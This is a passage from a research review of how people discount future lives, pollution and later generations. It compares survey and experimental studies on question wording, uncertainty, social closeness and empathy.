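Graham and colleagues see their results as challenging the assumption, built into standard policy appraisal, that people prefer policies that benefit their own generation most. On this view, earlier surveys found heavy discounting largely because they asked a leading question and let respondents doubt that the later programme would work. Frederick's finding that many question formats show no discount supports this explanation.

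However, avoiding choice questions does not always eliminate discounting. Most of the Polish respondents in Foltyn-Zarychta's survey gave later lives less weight even though they filled in their own numbers, with no suggested answer. A hint in the wording can therefore explain only part of the discount in the American polls.

Questions about generations have their own bias, because a respondent who reads "your children's generation" may think of their own children. Graham and colleagues accept that the answers probably reflect family ties as well as a wider concern for the future. Their flood question only partly tests this. When the equal split was available, the share choosing Policy A rose from 13% to 29%, which suggests that people showed more concern for later generations when human lives were at stake. But the question also mentioned children and grandchildren, so it does not show how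 people would answer if family were not mentioned.

Family feeling can't fully explain why people rejected Policy A, since most people without children rejected it too. But it may mean that a question that stops at grandchildren is a poor guide to how people value more distant generations. Mogensen uses "discounting for kinship" to mean giving later generations less weight because one is less closely related to them. Someone who reasons this way might protect their grandchildren as much as themselves and still give little weight to people born in 2300.

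The word "generation" also leaves unclear when lives would be saved. The three British policies would all run for 30 years from the following year. A 65-year-old may have grandchildren at school, and a life in the grandchildren's generation could be saved in the first year. Such a respondent may choose Policy B to put the young before the old, without having any view about lives in the distant future. The American polls had found a strong preference for saving younger people even when there was no delay. But Graham and colleagues' older respondents were more likely to choose Policy A, so a preference for saving the young was evidently not the main influence on them.

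Policy C may have been popular simply because it lay between the other two in what it gave the respondent's own generation, and people offered three options often avoid the extremes. When Graham and colleagues replaced its equal split with a rising one, the share choosing it fell only from 54% to 51% for lives and stayed at 40% for floods. If people had chosen it mainly because it was equal, the share should have dropped further. Among those who chose an extreme, Policy A was half as popular as B in the first question about lives, about as popular in the second, and more popular in both questions about floods. These answers give little sign of a strong preference for any one generation.

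Frederick's 80% can be reconciled with heavy discounting. Suppose a person gives the next generation half the weight of their own and the one after that a quarter, and feels that the first lives saved in any generation matter most, so that the value of saving people grows with the square root of their number. For them, saving 300 lives in their own generation is worth 17.3, the square root of 300. Saving 100 lives in each of three generations is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5, or 17.5, so they narrowly prefer the equal split. But if each programme helped only one generation, the same person would need 400 lives saved in the next generation, or 1,600 in the one after, to match 100 saved now. These are trade-off ratios of 4 and 16, compared with American medians of 6 at 25 years and 11 at 50.

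The example shows that one person could consistently give both kinds of answer. People can't spread benefits in an all-or-nothing choice between two dates, so someone who dislikes leaving any generation without help can only show this by choosing which one to leave out.

The same reasoning doesn't explain the British results. Policy A saves some lives in all three generations, and the person in the example would choose it in both versions of the question. To prefer the equal split, someone would have to give their grandchildren's generation at least 77% of the weight of their own, a discount of about 0.5% a year over 50 years. Four times as many people chose the equal split as chose Policy A. Even allowing for the middle option's appeal and the mention of family, this result is the strongest evidence among these studies that many people do not discount the next two generations heavily.

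### Which question resembles a real decision

The American polls began with a problem that regulators face. Cropper and colleagues describe it in terms of cost per life saved, which officials use to rank programmes. The dispute was over whether that cost is higher when a programme saves lives later. The programmes save anonymous people at different times and often in different numbers. The choice between 100 lives now and some larger number later shares these features.

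The question about three generations resembles choices about flood defences and cuts in emissions, which bring benefits over many decades and which politicians often defend by talking about children and grandchildren. In that respect, a policy that spreads benefits across generations is more realistic than one that saves everybody in a single year. But real options seldom save exactly the same number of lives, and people who want a fair distribution usually have to give up something to get it. Because Graham and colleagues kept the totals equal, the answers show which distribution people prefer but not how many lives they would sacrifice for it.

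The choice between dates is therefore closer to the real decision of an official who has to compare programmes, provided respondents believe that both programmes would work. A better question, which none of these surveys asked, would combine the two designs by describing anonymous lives saved in each decade, letting the totals differ, and offering the later lives at a range of prices.

Those respondents' choices also had no real consequences. In *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, Freitas-Groff and Makkar (2024) designed an experiment with real consequences. Respondents choose how many meals for homeless people, and how much clean water, will be donated now or in twenty years. The experiment also compares these choices with the decisions people make for themselves.

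If the answers depend so much on the question, people do not have one fixed discount rate for lives that surveys measure imperfectly. A single rate can still serve as an accounting rule. Sunstein and Rowell (2007) give the example of an agency that values a life at $8 million. Without discounting, saving a life 100 years from now justifies spending $8 million today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it justifies only about $580. Sunstein and Rowell treat how to discount the benefits of regulation as a separate question from what the present generation owes to later ones.

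A discount rate is meaningful as a description of public opinion only alongside the question that produced it. The choice format probably gives a rate near the top of the plausible range, because the hint in the question and doubts about the later programme push it upward. Questions with equal totals and named generations probably give a rate near the bottom, because people can choose the fair option without reducing the total and are reminded of their families. For the generations of people's children and grandchildren, the range runs from several per cent a year to about zero. At 5% a year, a life saved 50 years from now counts about 9% as much as one saved today, and at zero it counts the same.

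## Whether people discount future disasters and environmental damage

Many of the future harms people fear, such as polluted groundwater, leaking nuclear waste or a changed climate, are not measured in deaths. To study how people discount these harms, psychologists ask them how serious a harm would be at different dates, how much effort they would put into preventing it, or how much of it later would be as bad as a given amount now. Someone who would rather have 30 days of smog next year than 21 days of smog now is discounting future smog.

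### People who do not discount at all

Early evidence came from attitudes to nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for thousands of years. Svenson and Karlsson (1989), in *Decision‐Making, Time Horizons, and Risk in the Very Long‐Term Perspective*, questioned several groups, including engineering students, retired people and experts on nuclear fuel. The groups disagreed about how far ahead planners should look, and people discounted future harms at very different rates. But a substantial proportion of every group did not discount harm from nuclear waste at all. Svenson and Karlsson also asked what probability of a harmful outcome people would accept at different points in the future. Many people gave incoherent answers, so their views about the distant future may be less settled than their refusal to discount suggests.

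Hendrickx and Nicolaij (2004) asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, the seriousness of harm that would arrive in a month, 2 years or 25 years. Two of their four short scenarios were about pollution of soil and water, one was about an unexpected bill for house repairs, and one was about a disease. According to Kaplan, Reed and McKerchar (2014), in *Using a Visual Analogue Scale to Assess Delay, Social, and Probability Discounting*, the ratings were fairly high and did not differ across the three delays.

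Gattig and Hendrickx (2007) reviewed studies of this kind and found that 30% to 50% of participants did not discount environmental risks. In the Polish survey, only about 20% did not discount lives over long delays. Gattig and Hendrickx concluded that people discount environmental risks less than other outcomes. However, none of the studies they reviewed compared the environment directly with money, and most research on money was about winning it, whereas the environmental studies were about damage.

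### Gains and losses

In *Discounting Future Green*, Hardisty and Weber (2009) compared how people discount money and air quality in three online experiments with 65, 118 and 146 Americans. Participants imagined winning a $250 lottery prize or paying a parking fine, now or in a year. They also imagined a temporary change in local emissions rules that would make the air cleaner or dirtier for a few weeks. For each outcome, they made a series of choices between an immediate version and a later one of a different size. Hardisty and Weber used these choices to find which immediate and later versions each participant considered equally good or bad.

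The second experiment recruited people from the ten postal areas with the worst air in the United States and added scenarios about health. The table shows the average answers. (The yearly rates use the formula from the start of the report, and the last column includes people who preferred to suffer a loss sooner or enjoy a gain later.)

| Outcome | Amount now | Equivalent in one year | Yearly rate | Share who did not discount |
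|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning money | $250 | $395 | 46% | 3% |
| Losing money | $250 | $267.50 | 7% | 29% |
| Cleaner air | 40 points on an air quality index | 58 points | 37% | 10% |
| Dirtier air | 40 points | 45.2 points | 12% | 25% |
| Better health | 12 weeks | 21.2 weeks | 57% | 7% |
| Worse health | 12 weeks | 11.9 weeks | −1% | 43% |

People discounted gains far more than losses in every case, but how much they discounted did not differ significantly between money and air quality. In the first experiment, 35% did not discount dirtier air and 28% did not discount a parking fine. Earlier studies may therefore have found so many non-discounters because they asked about losses, which many people do not discount even when the loss is financial. Ioannou and Sadeh (2016), in *Time preferences and risk aversion*, also found no significant difference between money and the environment in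 an experiment that gave participants real incentives.

People who discounted a lottery prize steeply tended to discount cleaner air steeply too (a correlation of 0.68 in the first experiment), but their discount rate for the prize was a poor predictor of their rate for dirtier air.

The third experiment tested a longer delay. On average, people found 28 days of dirtier air starting now as bad as 34 days starting in a year or 58 days starting in ten years. Those answers imply yearly discount rates of 19% over one year and 7% over ten, so the rate for air pollution falls as the delay grows, as it does for lives.

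These results need some caution because Hardisty and Weber dropped between a fifth and nearly a third of the people they recruited, mostly for inconsistent answers. The lottery question also produced a much higher discount rate in the second experiment than in the first, perhaps because the choices appeared in the opposite order. But the gap between gains and losses appeared in all three experiments and is too large for these problems to explain.

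It is less clear why people discount losses so little. One possible explanation is that they dread unpleasant events and want to get them over with. That motive applies only to a person's own future, since nobody can get a disaster over with for people who will be alive in a century. The fact that people discount their own future fines and illnesses only slightly therefore does not show that they care strongly about later generations.

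Better evidence on that point comes from people choosing for society. Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, gave 363 people choices between public projects affecting air pollution, forests or soil fertility, and repeated the experiment with another 183. They separated two reasons for weighting the future differently. One is pure time preference. The other is inequality aversion, which means giving more weight to whoever has less. The two combine in a standard formula:

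discount rate = pure time preference + inequality aversion × yearly growth in environmental quality

Venmans and Groom estimated inequality aversion at 2.0 when the environment was getting worse. If air quality falls by 1% a year, this lowers the discount rate by 2 percentage points, so a person with a pure time preference of 1% has a discount rate of −1%. This person values clean air in the future more than clean air now, because people will have less of it then. The participants also had a lower pure time preference for losses than for gains, so the difference that Hardisty and Weber found in private choices also appears in choices about a public good.

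The formula implies that people whom a disaster would leave much worse off than those alive today should get extra weight. It is a weaker guide to how the public reasons. Estimates of both quantities changed with the context, and Venmans and Groom conclude that no single version of the formula describes people's choices.

Asking about lives lost rather than lives saved also changes the timing people prefer. EPA's workshop proceedings *Economic Valuation of Mortality Risk Reduction* (2001) summarise an experiment in which Robin Keller, Jeffery Guyse and Thomas Eppel asked 75 business students to rank five ways of distributing lives saved, or lives lost, over three years. Fewer than half ranked first the sequence that discounting requires, with lives saved as early as possible or lost as late as possible. When the question was about deaths, many wanted to spread them evenly, and some explained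 that they did not want a big hit in any one year. People may therefore judge a sudden catastrophe worse than the same number of deaths spread over decades, whenever it happens.

### Moral concern and blame

Böhm and Pfister (2005) found in an experiment that delay had little effect on how people judged environmental risks, and concluded that the strong moral component of these risks makes people discount them less. Hardisty and Weber objected that the scenarios described losses to other people, whereas studies of discounting money typically offer gains to the participant. Either difference could have lowered the discount without any moral concern for the environment.

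Hardisty and Weber's experiments cannot settle whether moral concerns change how people discount environmental damage. In the scenarios about air, transport and rubbish, they told people to consider only their personal preference, which removes much of the reason for a moral response. People thinking about themselves discounted dirtier air about as much as a fine, but people thinking about a duty to others might answer differently. Moral views did affect how much people valued clean air at a single date. In a separate test with 180 people, those who thought nobody should trade environmental goods for money valued a change in air quality three to four times as highly as those who saw nothing wrong with such trades.

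Researchers have also studied moral concern by varying who is to blame. In four experiments, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found that people judged the same damage, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, to be worse when humans caused it than when nature did. Sargisson and Schöner (2020), in *Hyperbolic Discounting with Environmental Outcomes across Time, Space, and Probability*, tested whether concern also fades more slowly with time when humans are to blame. They told 224 students at the University of Groningen that polluted groundwater would reach their garden and drinking water after between one month and 80 years. Half were told the pollution came from a coal power plant, and the others that it came from a forest fire started by lightning.

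The typical student was more concerned about pollution from the power plant than from the fire, but the cause had no significant overall effect on how quickly ratings fell with delay. There was some evidence that concern fell more slowly with delay than willingness to spend time on the problem when the pollution came from the power plant, whereas the two fell at about the same rate when it came from the fire.

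This is a mild test of a moral framing, because the harm fell on the student's own garden and the student had done nothing wrong. A question about leaving waste for other people's great-grandchildren would appeal more directly to duty, as the nuclear waste study probably did. What is at stake also matters. In the British survey, more people put their own generation first when asked about floods than when asked about lives. There is good evidence that people see a harm as worse when someone is to blame, but little evidence that they discount it less.

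### Why seriousness stays flat while willingness to act falls

Kaplan and colleagues took one of the pollution stories from Hendrickx and Nicolaij and changed the question. They asked 163 American undergraduates to imagine owning a farm that polluted groundwater would reach after one month, 6 months, or 1, 3, 5 or 10 years. For each delay the students marked on a line from 0 to 100 how concerned they were, and then what percentage of their time they would spend to fix the problem. Both ratings fell. To describe the decline, Kaplan and colleagues used the formula

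rating = 100 / (1 + k × delay)

where a larger k means a faster fall. The rating drops to half its maximum when the delay equals 1/k, which was 4.4 years for concern and 2.6 years for time spent. After ten years the formula gives about 31 for concern and 21 for time.

Willingness to act also faded faster than concern when the harm was less likely or fell on someone else. Students imagined that the farm belonged to different people on a list of 100, ordered from their closest friend or relative to an acquaintance. Concern had halved by the 38th person, and willingness to spend time had halved by the 15th.

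Sargisson and Schöner repeated the test of delay with their Groningen students. Using the same formula, they estimated that concern halved after about 6.4 years and willingness to act after about 1.6. But the formula fitted less well, and students remained more concerned at the longest delays than it predicted. A formula with one more parameter, which lets the decline level off, fitted much better.

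The order of the questions may explain part of the gap between concern and willingness to act. Kaplan and colleagues listed the delays from shortest to longest. When Sargisson and Schöner did the same, willingness to act fell about twice as fast as concern, according to the formula that fit their data better. When they put the delays in random order, the two fell at the same average rate. People who see the delays in sequence may feel they should lower their answer each time.

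Still, the seriousness ratings in the earlier study did not fall at all over a 25-year delay, most likely because the questions measure different things. "How serious would this be?" is about the harm when it happens. Poisoned drinking water is as bad in 2050 as it is today, so someone who gives the same rating for both dates is answering correctly. "How concerned are you?" is about a present feeling, which can reasonably be weaker when the danger is distant. A question about time or money is about what the person would give up now. People can rate every harm as very serious, but they can't spend most of their time on all of them.

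The five-point scale may also contribute to the flat ratings. If people already rate a harm a month away at 4 or 5, they have little room to rate another harm as worse. Flat ratings are therefore weak evidence that people would sacrifice as much to prevent a distant disaster as an imminent one.

People can also be less willing to act on a distant threat for practical reasons, even if they don't value the future less. Suppose protecting the farm takes 300 hours of work. If the pollution arrives in a month, the work takes more than 60% of the owner's waking hours. If it arrives in ten years, the owner can spread the work over 30 hours a year, or about 0.5% of waking hours. An owner who cares equally about pollution at either date should still be willing to give a much lower percentage of their time to prevent the later one.

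Because savings grow, people can also pay less now to prevent a later disaster without considering it less serious. At 5% annual interest, someone who would pay $1,000 in 25 years to prevent a disaster at that time needs to set aside only about $295 today. Few people seem to reason this way about the environment, however. When Hardisty and Weber asked participants in their third experiment what they had been thinking, 20% mentioned interest or investment in connection with money, and none did in connection with air quality. Some instead mentioned doubts, such as whether a programme planned for ten years' time would ever start.

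Even actual spending is hard to interpret. Carson and Roth Tran (2009) point out that purchases that seem to reveal high discount rates also depend on what buyers know, what they can afford, how much trouble the purchase is and what they expect to happen. A person with little spare money may pay nothing towards preventing a disaster in 2060 and still think it would be as bad as one tomorrow.

The longest delay in the Groningen experiment was 80 years. The students were about 20 years old on average, so they would have been about 100 when the imagined pollution reached their garden. Some may have given low ratings because they expected to be dead by then. Their answers show how far people discount harm to themselves. To measure how people discount disasters that would strike later generations, researchers need to specify who would suffer.

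## Why distant lives get less weight

People who would rather save 100 lives now than 200 in 25 years may care less about later people, but they may also be choosing out of doubt or self-interest. To tell these motives apart, researchers first asked respondents for their reasons, and have since run experiments that change one suspected cause at a time.

### The reasons people give

In two of the American polls, Cropper and colleagues asked everyone who had chosen to save lives in the present both times to explain why in their own words. In the Washington poll, where the later lives were 25 or 50 years away, 32% said that one should live day by day, 31% said that later technology would provide ways to save people, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. In the national poll, with delays of 5 or 10 years, the shares giving these reasons were 21%, 23% and 11%, and a further 10% wanted to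 solve the problem now.

Only the first answer resembles pure time preference, and it mostly restates the choice instead of explaining it. People who gave the answers about technology and uncertainty may value later lives fully but doubt that Program B would save any more of them. They made up 47% of this group in the Washington poll and 34% in the national one, which is consistent with doubt growing with the delay, although the two polls also sampled different populations. Doubt cannot fully explain the discounting, because the average discount rate fell only modestly when Cropper and colleagues removed the people who expected society to save the later lives some other way. The researchers also point out that people can say "technology will take care of it" to mean that future generations should look after themselves.

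In each poll, fewer than 2% of those who always chose the present gave the number of lives saved as their reason. People who always chose the later programme gave that reason far more often. In the Washington poll, 29% of them said the later programme saved more lives, and half said they wanted to make the future better.

The reasons people give after choosing are weak evidence of why they chose, since they may be justifying an answer they reached some other way. Few people would tell an interviewer that they were thinking of themselves, so self-interest may have influenced more than the 7% in each poll who said that the life they saved might be their own or a relative's.

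### Age and children

Cropper and colleagues also looked for self-interest by asking respondents in the national poll whether they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families. Forty per cent said they had, but these people were not significantly more likely to choose Program A. The question does not distinguish people worried about their own health from people worried about their grandchildren, and those two concerns favour different programmes.

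The second test compared people who stood to gain different amounts. Older people are less likely to live to see a later programme, so if answers are partly selfish, their discount rates should be higher, and they were. For delays of 25 years or more, each extra ten years of age raised the yearly rate by about 0.7 percentage points. Over a 25-year delay, a 70-year-old would therefore ask for about twice as many later lives as an otherwise similar 30-year-old. For delays of ten years or less, each extra ten years of age raised the rate by a full percentage point.

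Having children under 18 at home raised the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points for the long delays and made no clear difference for the short ones. Cropper and colleagues expected this pattern because a small child will still need as much protection in five years but will be an adult in 25. Over 25 years, the parents in the poll would want about 1.4 times as many later lives saved as similar people without children at home.

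Parents' wish to protect their children can produce both this result and one that seems to contradict it, from the British survey about three generations. In that survey, people who had never raised a child were more likely to favour their own generation. When a question is about dates, parents protect their children by saving lives now, but when it refers to "your children's generation", they do so by choosing the later lives.

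Cropper and colleagues found that Black respondents' discount rates over the long delays were about 3 percentage points higher than others', after controlling for income and education, neither of which had an effect of its own. They suggest that cultural factors or shorter life expectancy could explain the difference. If life expectancy is the reason, the higher rates also reflect self-interest.

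Self-interest still doesn't explain most of the discount. By the same estimates, a white 30-year-old with no children at home would value saving about four lives in 25 years the same as saving one today, even though they could expect to be alive to benefit from either programme.

### How sure people need to be

Probability discounting means giving an outcome less weight because it is less certain. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law et al., 2024) examines probability discounting for lives at different points in time, using six studies of 5,095 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

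In the first study, 246 people each made 44 choices. One option was always to save one person living today, with certainty. The other was to save ten people living 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now, with a chance of success that rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

Suppose a participant chooses to save one person today when the chance of saving ten people later is 70% or less, and chooses the ten when it is 80% or more. Law et al. place the switch halfway, at 75%, and subtract it from 100% to get an indifference point of 25%. This is the most uncertainty the participant will accept before preferring to save the person today, so a low indifference point means that later lives count for little. Someone who gave every life equal weight and multiplied lives by probability would switch at 10%, because a 10% chance of saving ten people saves one life on average. Their indifference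 point would be 90%.

Participants accepted less uncertainty the further in the future the ten people lived. The change was small, about a third of a standard deviation between 100 and 100,000 years, and was measured in only a minority of the sample. Law et al. could calculate indifference points only for people who switched exactly once, so they excluded anyone who gave the same answer throughout or went back and forth. In the first study, 64 of the 246 participants remained.

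These exclusions probably removed many of the people who discount most. Nearly everyone who never switched must have preferred saving one person today even to saving ten later for certain, since always choosing the later ten would mean choosing them even at a 0% chance, which makes no sense. In Cropper's polls, the median respondent wanted 44 lives saved in a century for one saved now, so more than half of those respondents would have had no indifference point in this task.

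Law et al. also fitted a statistical model to the choices of all 246 people. They estimated that the typical participant would choose ten people a century from now over one today only if the chance of saving the ten was at least about 82%. The estimates for longer delays are less stable, but the estimated chance required is above 100%, so the typical participant would choose the one person today whatever the chance.

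### One later life and ten later lives

The next study, with 489 new participants, compared saving one person today with saving one person later. This time, the person today had a 50% chance of being saved, and the chance for the later person varied. Another 499 people answered the same questions with ten later lives instead of one. For people with a clear switching point, the table shows the average chance of success at which the later lives matched the life today. Each trade-off ratio is the number of later lives multiplied by that chance and divided by one half.

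| Delay | Chance needed for one later life | Implied trade-off ratio | Chance needed for ten later lives | Implied trade-off ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 58.4% | 1.2 | 51.8% | 10.4 |
| 1,000 years | 60.1% | 1.2 | 56.6% | 11.3 |
| 10,000 years | 62.1% | 1.2 | 60.5% | 12.1 |
| 100,000 years | 65.5% | 1.3 | 62.7% | 12.5 |

For one life in 100 years, the ratio is 58.4 divided by 50, or 1.17. Dividing its natural logarithm, 0.155, by 100 years gives a discount rate of about 0.16% a year. Cropper's respondents had a median rate of 3.8% a year over the same period.

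Part of this gap comes from the study's design. A person who values a later life at less than half of a present one will choose a 50% chance of saving someone today even over a certain rescue later, so they never switch and are left out of the average. The highest switching point Law et al. could record was between 90% and 100%, which implies valuing one present life as much as 1.9 later ones, a discount rate of 0.64% a year. Nobody could have shown a rate as high as 3.8%, however little they cared about people in the next century. Only 154 of the 489 participants had a clear switching point at every date.

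Law et al. also reversed the question, fixing the chance of saving the later person at 50% and varying the chance of saving the person today. In this version, even someone who cares little about later people can switch, and 358 participants switched. On average, they treated a 50% chance of saving a person in 100 years as equal to a 36.5% chance of saving one today. That is a ratio of 1.4. The yearly discount rate is 0.31%, twice the first estimate but still very low. For a person 100,000 years from now, the matching chance for the person today was 21.8%, a ratio of 2.3.

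The answers about ten lives are harder to reconcile with any discount rate. If a 58.4% chance of saving one later person is as good as a 50% chance of saving someone today, then a 5.8% chance of saving ten later people should be just as good. Participants required 51.8%, less than seven points below what they required for one.

This is insensitivity to the number of lives, as in the American poll where almost the same share chose the present whether the alternative was 1,000 or 15,000 later lives. Some participants may simply have picked whichever rescue was more likely to work. They would then switch at close to 50% whether the later programme saved one person or ten, and the averages at 100 years are close to that figure.

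The task therefore does not measure a stable discount rate. For a delay of 100 years, it gives an annual rate of 0.16% when one later life is at stake and 2.3% when ten are. The second figure is closer to Cropper's, but only because participants gave so little weight to the other nine lives. Different people answered the two versions, and each average leaves out participants without a clear switching point, but neither fact could plausibly explain a gap this large.

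Participants tolerated more uncertainty when it affected a person living today. Law et al. see this as a double standard and conclude that doubt and distance in time compound each other. But as they acknowledge at one point, the same pattern would appear if people simply multiplied a life's value by the chance of saving it. Someone who values a life in 100 years at 86% of a life today would then want a 58% chance of saving the later life if they would accept a 50% chance for a life today. The pattern shows that participants valued later lives somewhat less, but not that uncertainty bothers them more when it concerns the future.

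### Does doubt lower concern, or the other way round?

People who say the future is too uncertain may have lost interest in later generations for that reason. Or they may have cared little to begin with and used uncertainty as a respectable excuse. Law et al. tested which comes first in their last three studies.

Law et al. measured concern for future people mainly with the Longtermism Beliefs Scale. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Participants rated seven statements that reflect this view on a slider from 0 to 100, once each for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. Law et al. averaged the 28 ratings. The researchers also asked whether participants supported legal reform to protect future generations, and whether governments, communities and the participants themselves should be doing more.

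The 960 participants in Study 3a first rated how sure they were that efforts today could reduce long-term risks, and averaged about 63%. They then read that experts put the certainty at no more than 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. Afterwards the groups averaged 39%, 55% and 72%. Concern for the future was slightly higher in the groups that read higher figures, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

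Study 3b repeated the experiment with 1,803 people and only the two extreme figures. This time, the group that read 90% scored about 7 points higher on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale than the group that read 10%. It also supported legal reform more, reported a stronger moral obligation to future people, and was slightly more likely to say that others should do more. Telling people that their efforts will probably work therefore raises their concern, though not by much.

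The experiment also shows that this effect can explain less than half of the link between doubt and low concern. Among participants who had read the same expert figure, those who were 10 points surer scored about 5 points higher on the scale. But when the expert figure made people 10 points surer, their scores rose by only about 2 points. The rest of the link may exist because hopeful people both expect success and care more, or because some participants set every slider high.

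Study 4 tested the reverse, whether low concern for future people makes people doubt that action would work, with 1,098 participants. Half imagined clearing broken glass from a hiking trail to prevent later injuries, then read an argument that everyone's welfare matters equally, whenever they live. The other half imagined taking enough water on a hike. The argument raised scores on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale from 61 to 65 and increased support for reform by a similar amount. It had no detectable effect on how sure people were that action would work (63% against 62%). Law et al. conclude that doubt reduces concern, but not the other way around.

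The second half of that conclusion is too strong. The argument raised concern by only 4 points. In this sample, people who scored 4 points higher on concern were about 2 points surer that action would work, so even if concern caused all of that difference, Law et al. should have expected an effect of only 2 points. The margin of error was more than 3 points either way, so the experiment was too weak to detect the excuse-making they were looking for. It is reasonable to conclude that doubt has some effect on concern, but whether concern also affects doubt remains open.

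People who read an expert figure of 10% or 90% moved less than halfway from their own opinion towards it. If participants were just as sceptical in the earlier life-saving choices, they may have treated a 58% chance of saving someone in a century as nearer 50%. That much disbelief would account for the whole discount at 100 years, even if nobody cared less about later people. This problem affects every study that asks respondents to assume a distant programme will work, including the American polls.

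### Social closeness and distance in time

Greene offers two arguments for his view that people discount later generations because those generations feel socially distant, and not because of their dates.

Greene's first argument is that impatience comes from the experience of waiting, and nobody waits for benefits that arrive after their death. Someone who prefers one cookie now to two in ten minutes dislikes waiting. Greene imagines that this person will spend the next ten hours unconscious in a stasis chamber, so that the wait feels like a few seconds. The earlier cookie then loses most of its appeal, although the actual delay is the same. Greene also cites experiments in which the preference for sooner pleasures shrank or vanished when people considered somebody else's experiences instead of their own.

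The second argument is that a preference based purely on dates would be arbitrary. At a constant rate of 5% a year, one death today outweighs several hundred million deaths in 400 years. Greene borrows a case from the economist Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit, in which a 21-year-old dies of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second dessert. Greene doubts that Cleopatra would care whether the victim lived in 1522 or 2022, since the victim would be a stranger to her either way. She might well care if the victim were a future queen. Researchers have no good evidence that people hold the arbitrary preference, so he thinks researchers should not attribute it to them.

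Social closeness would also explain why discount rates fall as the delay grows. If people feel attached to their children and grandchildren but equally indifferent to everyone born later, the weight they give to future lives stops falling after about a century, so the yearly discount rate has to shrink towards zero. The answers collected by Law et al. roughly fit this pattern, with a trade-off ratio that rose only from 1.2 at 100 years to 1.3 at 100,000 years.

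Other evidence fits the closeness explanation less well. Chapman found that it made little difference whether a life-saving programme helped people close to the respondent or distant from them. In Cropper's polls, the 100 people saved now were strangers too, so closeness could explain a preference for them only if respondents felt closer to a stranger today than to a stranger in 25 years.

Hagenbach and Saucet (2026), in *Intertemporal Universalism*, tested this with real money. Participants with nothing to gain themselves divided sums between two strangers who would take part in the experiment, or be paid, at different dates. Each participant made four decisions, and Hagenbach and Saucet carried out one chosen at random, recruiting and paying people months later where the decision required it.

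Participants gave more to strangers who took part or received their money today than to strangers who would do so 6, 12 or 24 months later. The difference largely disappeared when both strangers' dates were in the future. Participants also said they felt closer to the strangers in the present, and justified their choices by citing those strangers' immediate needs or greater commitment.

These results support Greene's view that felt closeness matters, but they also blur the contrast he draws. The date alone made the later stranger feel more distant, since someone who takes part in an experiment next year is no less similar or related to the participant than someone who takes part today. Greene allows for this by listing distance in time among the things that affect perceived closeness. On that reading, people respond to dates because dates change how close others feel.

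Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of the two explanations, *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, with 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. They measured how steeply students discounted benefits to socially distant people, delayed benefits, and benefits to later generations. Students who discounted less by social distance also discounted later generations less, as did those who discounted less by delay. Social distance was the stronger predictor, as Greene's theory would lead one to expect, but the link with delay suggests that impatience also plays a part. The results are correlations among students, so they cannot show that making people feel closer to future generations would change their choices.

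This distinction affects how governments might use such surveys. Greene suggests that descriptivists, who want policy to reflect the public's own preferences, should treat the part of the discount rate they call time preference as a rough estimate of social preference, and eventually measure social preference directly. Whether favouring those who are closer is a good reason to discount is a separate question. Mogensen explores whether kinship could justify it, and finds that the argument's apparent limitations largely disappear when the global community as a whole is making the decision, as with climate change.

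### Empathy and imagination

Frank Ramsey, the economist who in 1928 developed the framework for discounting future wellbeing, thought the practice was unjustified and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination". Recent experiments give him some support. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno (2024) found that people feel less empathy for another person's suffering when it lies in the future. Because of this decline, people gave less to a charity working for the future than to a similar one working in the present. Prompting people to imagine the future suffering more vividly made the decline smaller.

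Imagination probably also helps explain why certainty matters. Law et al. cite research in which people found it harder to picture future events vividly as they became less certain. People would then give an uncertain catastrophe less weight both because it may never happen and because it is hard to picture.

People place future generations further from the centre of their moral concern, as we would expect if they feel less empathy for them. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, asked 693 Americans to sort people, animals and things into circles, from 0 for outside moral concern to 3 for the innermost circle. Family and other members of people's own groups averaged 2.9. Outgroup members averaged about 1.6, as did animals and nature. Among most participants, a person living 100 years from now scored about 1.4, and one living 100,000 years from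 now scored 0.6.

The preprint *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* reports that people give future generations lower moral standing than present-day marginalised groups, animals and plants. Ordinary social distance cannot easily explain why people rank their own distant descendants below outgroups living today. Nor can kinship explain why the moral standing score, which was 0.9 for people living 1,000 years from now, was even lower for people living 100,000 years from now, since nobody has closer ties to the former than to the latter.

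Seeing future people as less human does not seem to explain why people give them lower moral standing. In a later study of 521 people, Syropoulos and colleagues found that participants rated future people 92 out of 100 on a scale of how fully human they are, and that this rating had no relation to the moral standing they gave them. Participants gave future people higher standing if they felt an obligation to help future generations, even at some sacrifice today, or if they identified with all of humanity. Identifying with all of humanity is a form of social closeness that extends to strangers, so its link to moral standing gives Greene's view some further support. The link between obligation and moral standing is less informative, since the two are nearly the same attitude.

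A minority of people show little or no decline. Syropoulos and colleagues classify people as longtermists if they score at least 75 on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale for people 1,000 years away and no lower for the later dates. In earlier research, 23.5% of Americans met this standard. These longtermists gave a person living in 100,000 years a score of 1.35, more than twice the score other participants gave. In this first study they also showed more moral concern for present-day outgroups and nature. Syropoulos and colleagues did not find this extra concern in every later study, but they found no sign that longtermists care less about people living now.

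Even the decline in concern depends partly on how researchers ask. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) asked 903 people to rate seven statements, such as "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time", on a scale from 1 to 7. Each of four groups first rated the statements for people living either 100, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 years ahead, and all four groups averaged between 6.0 and 6.1. Participants then rated the statements for the other dates. Those who had started at 100 years lowered their ratings step by step to 5.5 for 10,000 years, while those who had started at 10,000 years gave nearly the same high rating for every date.

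When Syropoulos and colleagues later showed people all the dates together, up to a million years ahead, most people's ratings fell steeply. Someone considering one date alone can agree that the future matters without giving anything up, so nearly everyone agrees. Comparing the dates forces people to rank generations, as the choice between Program A and Program B does.

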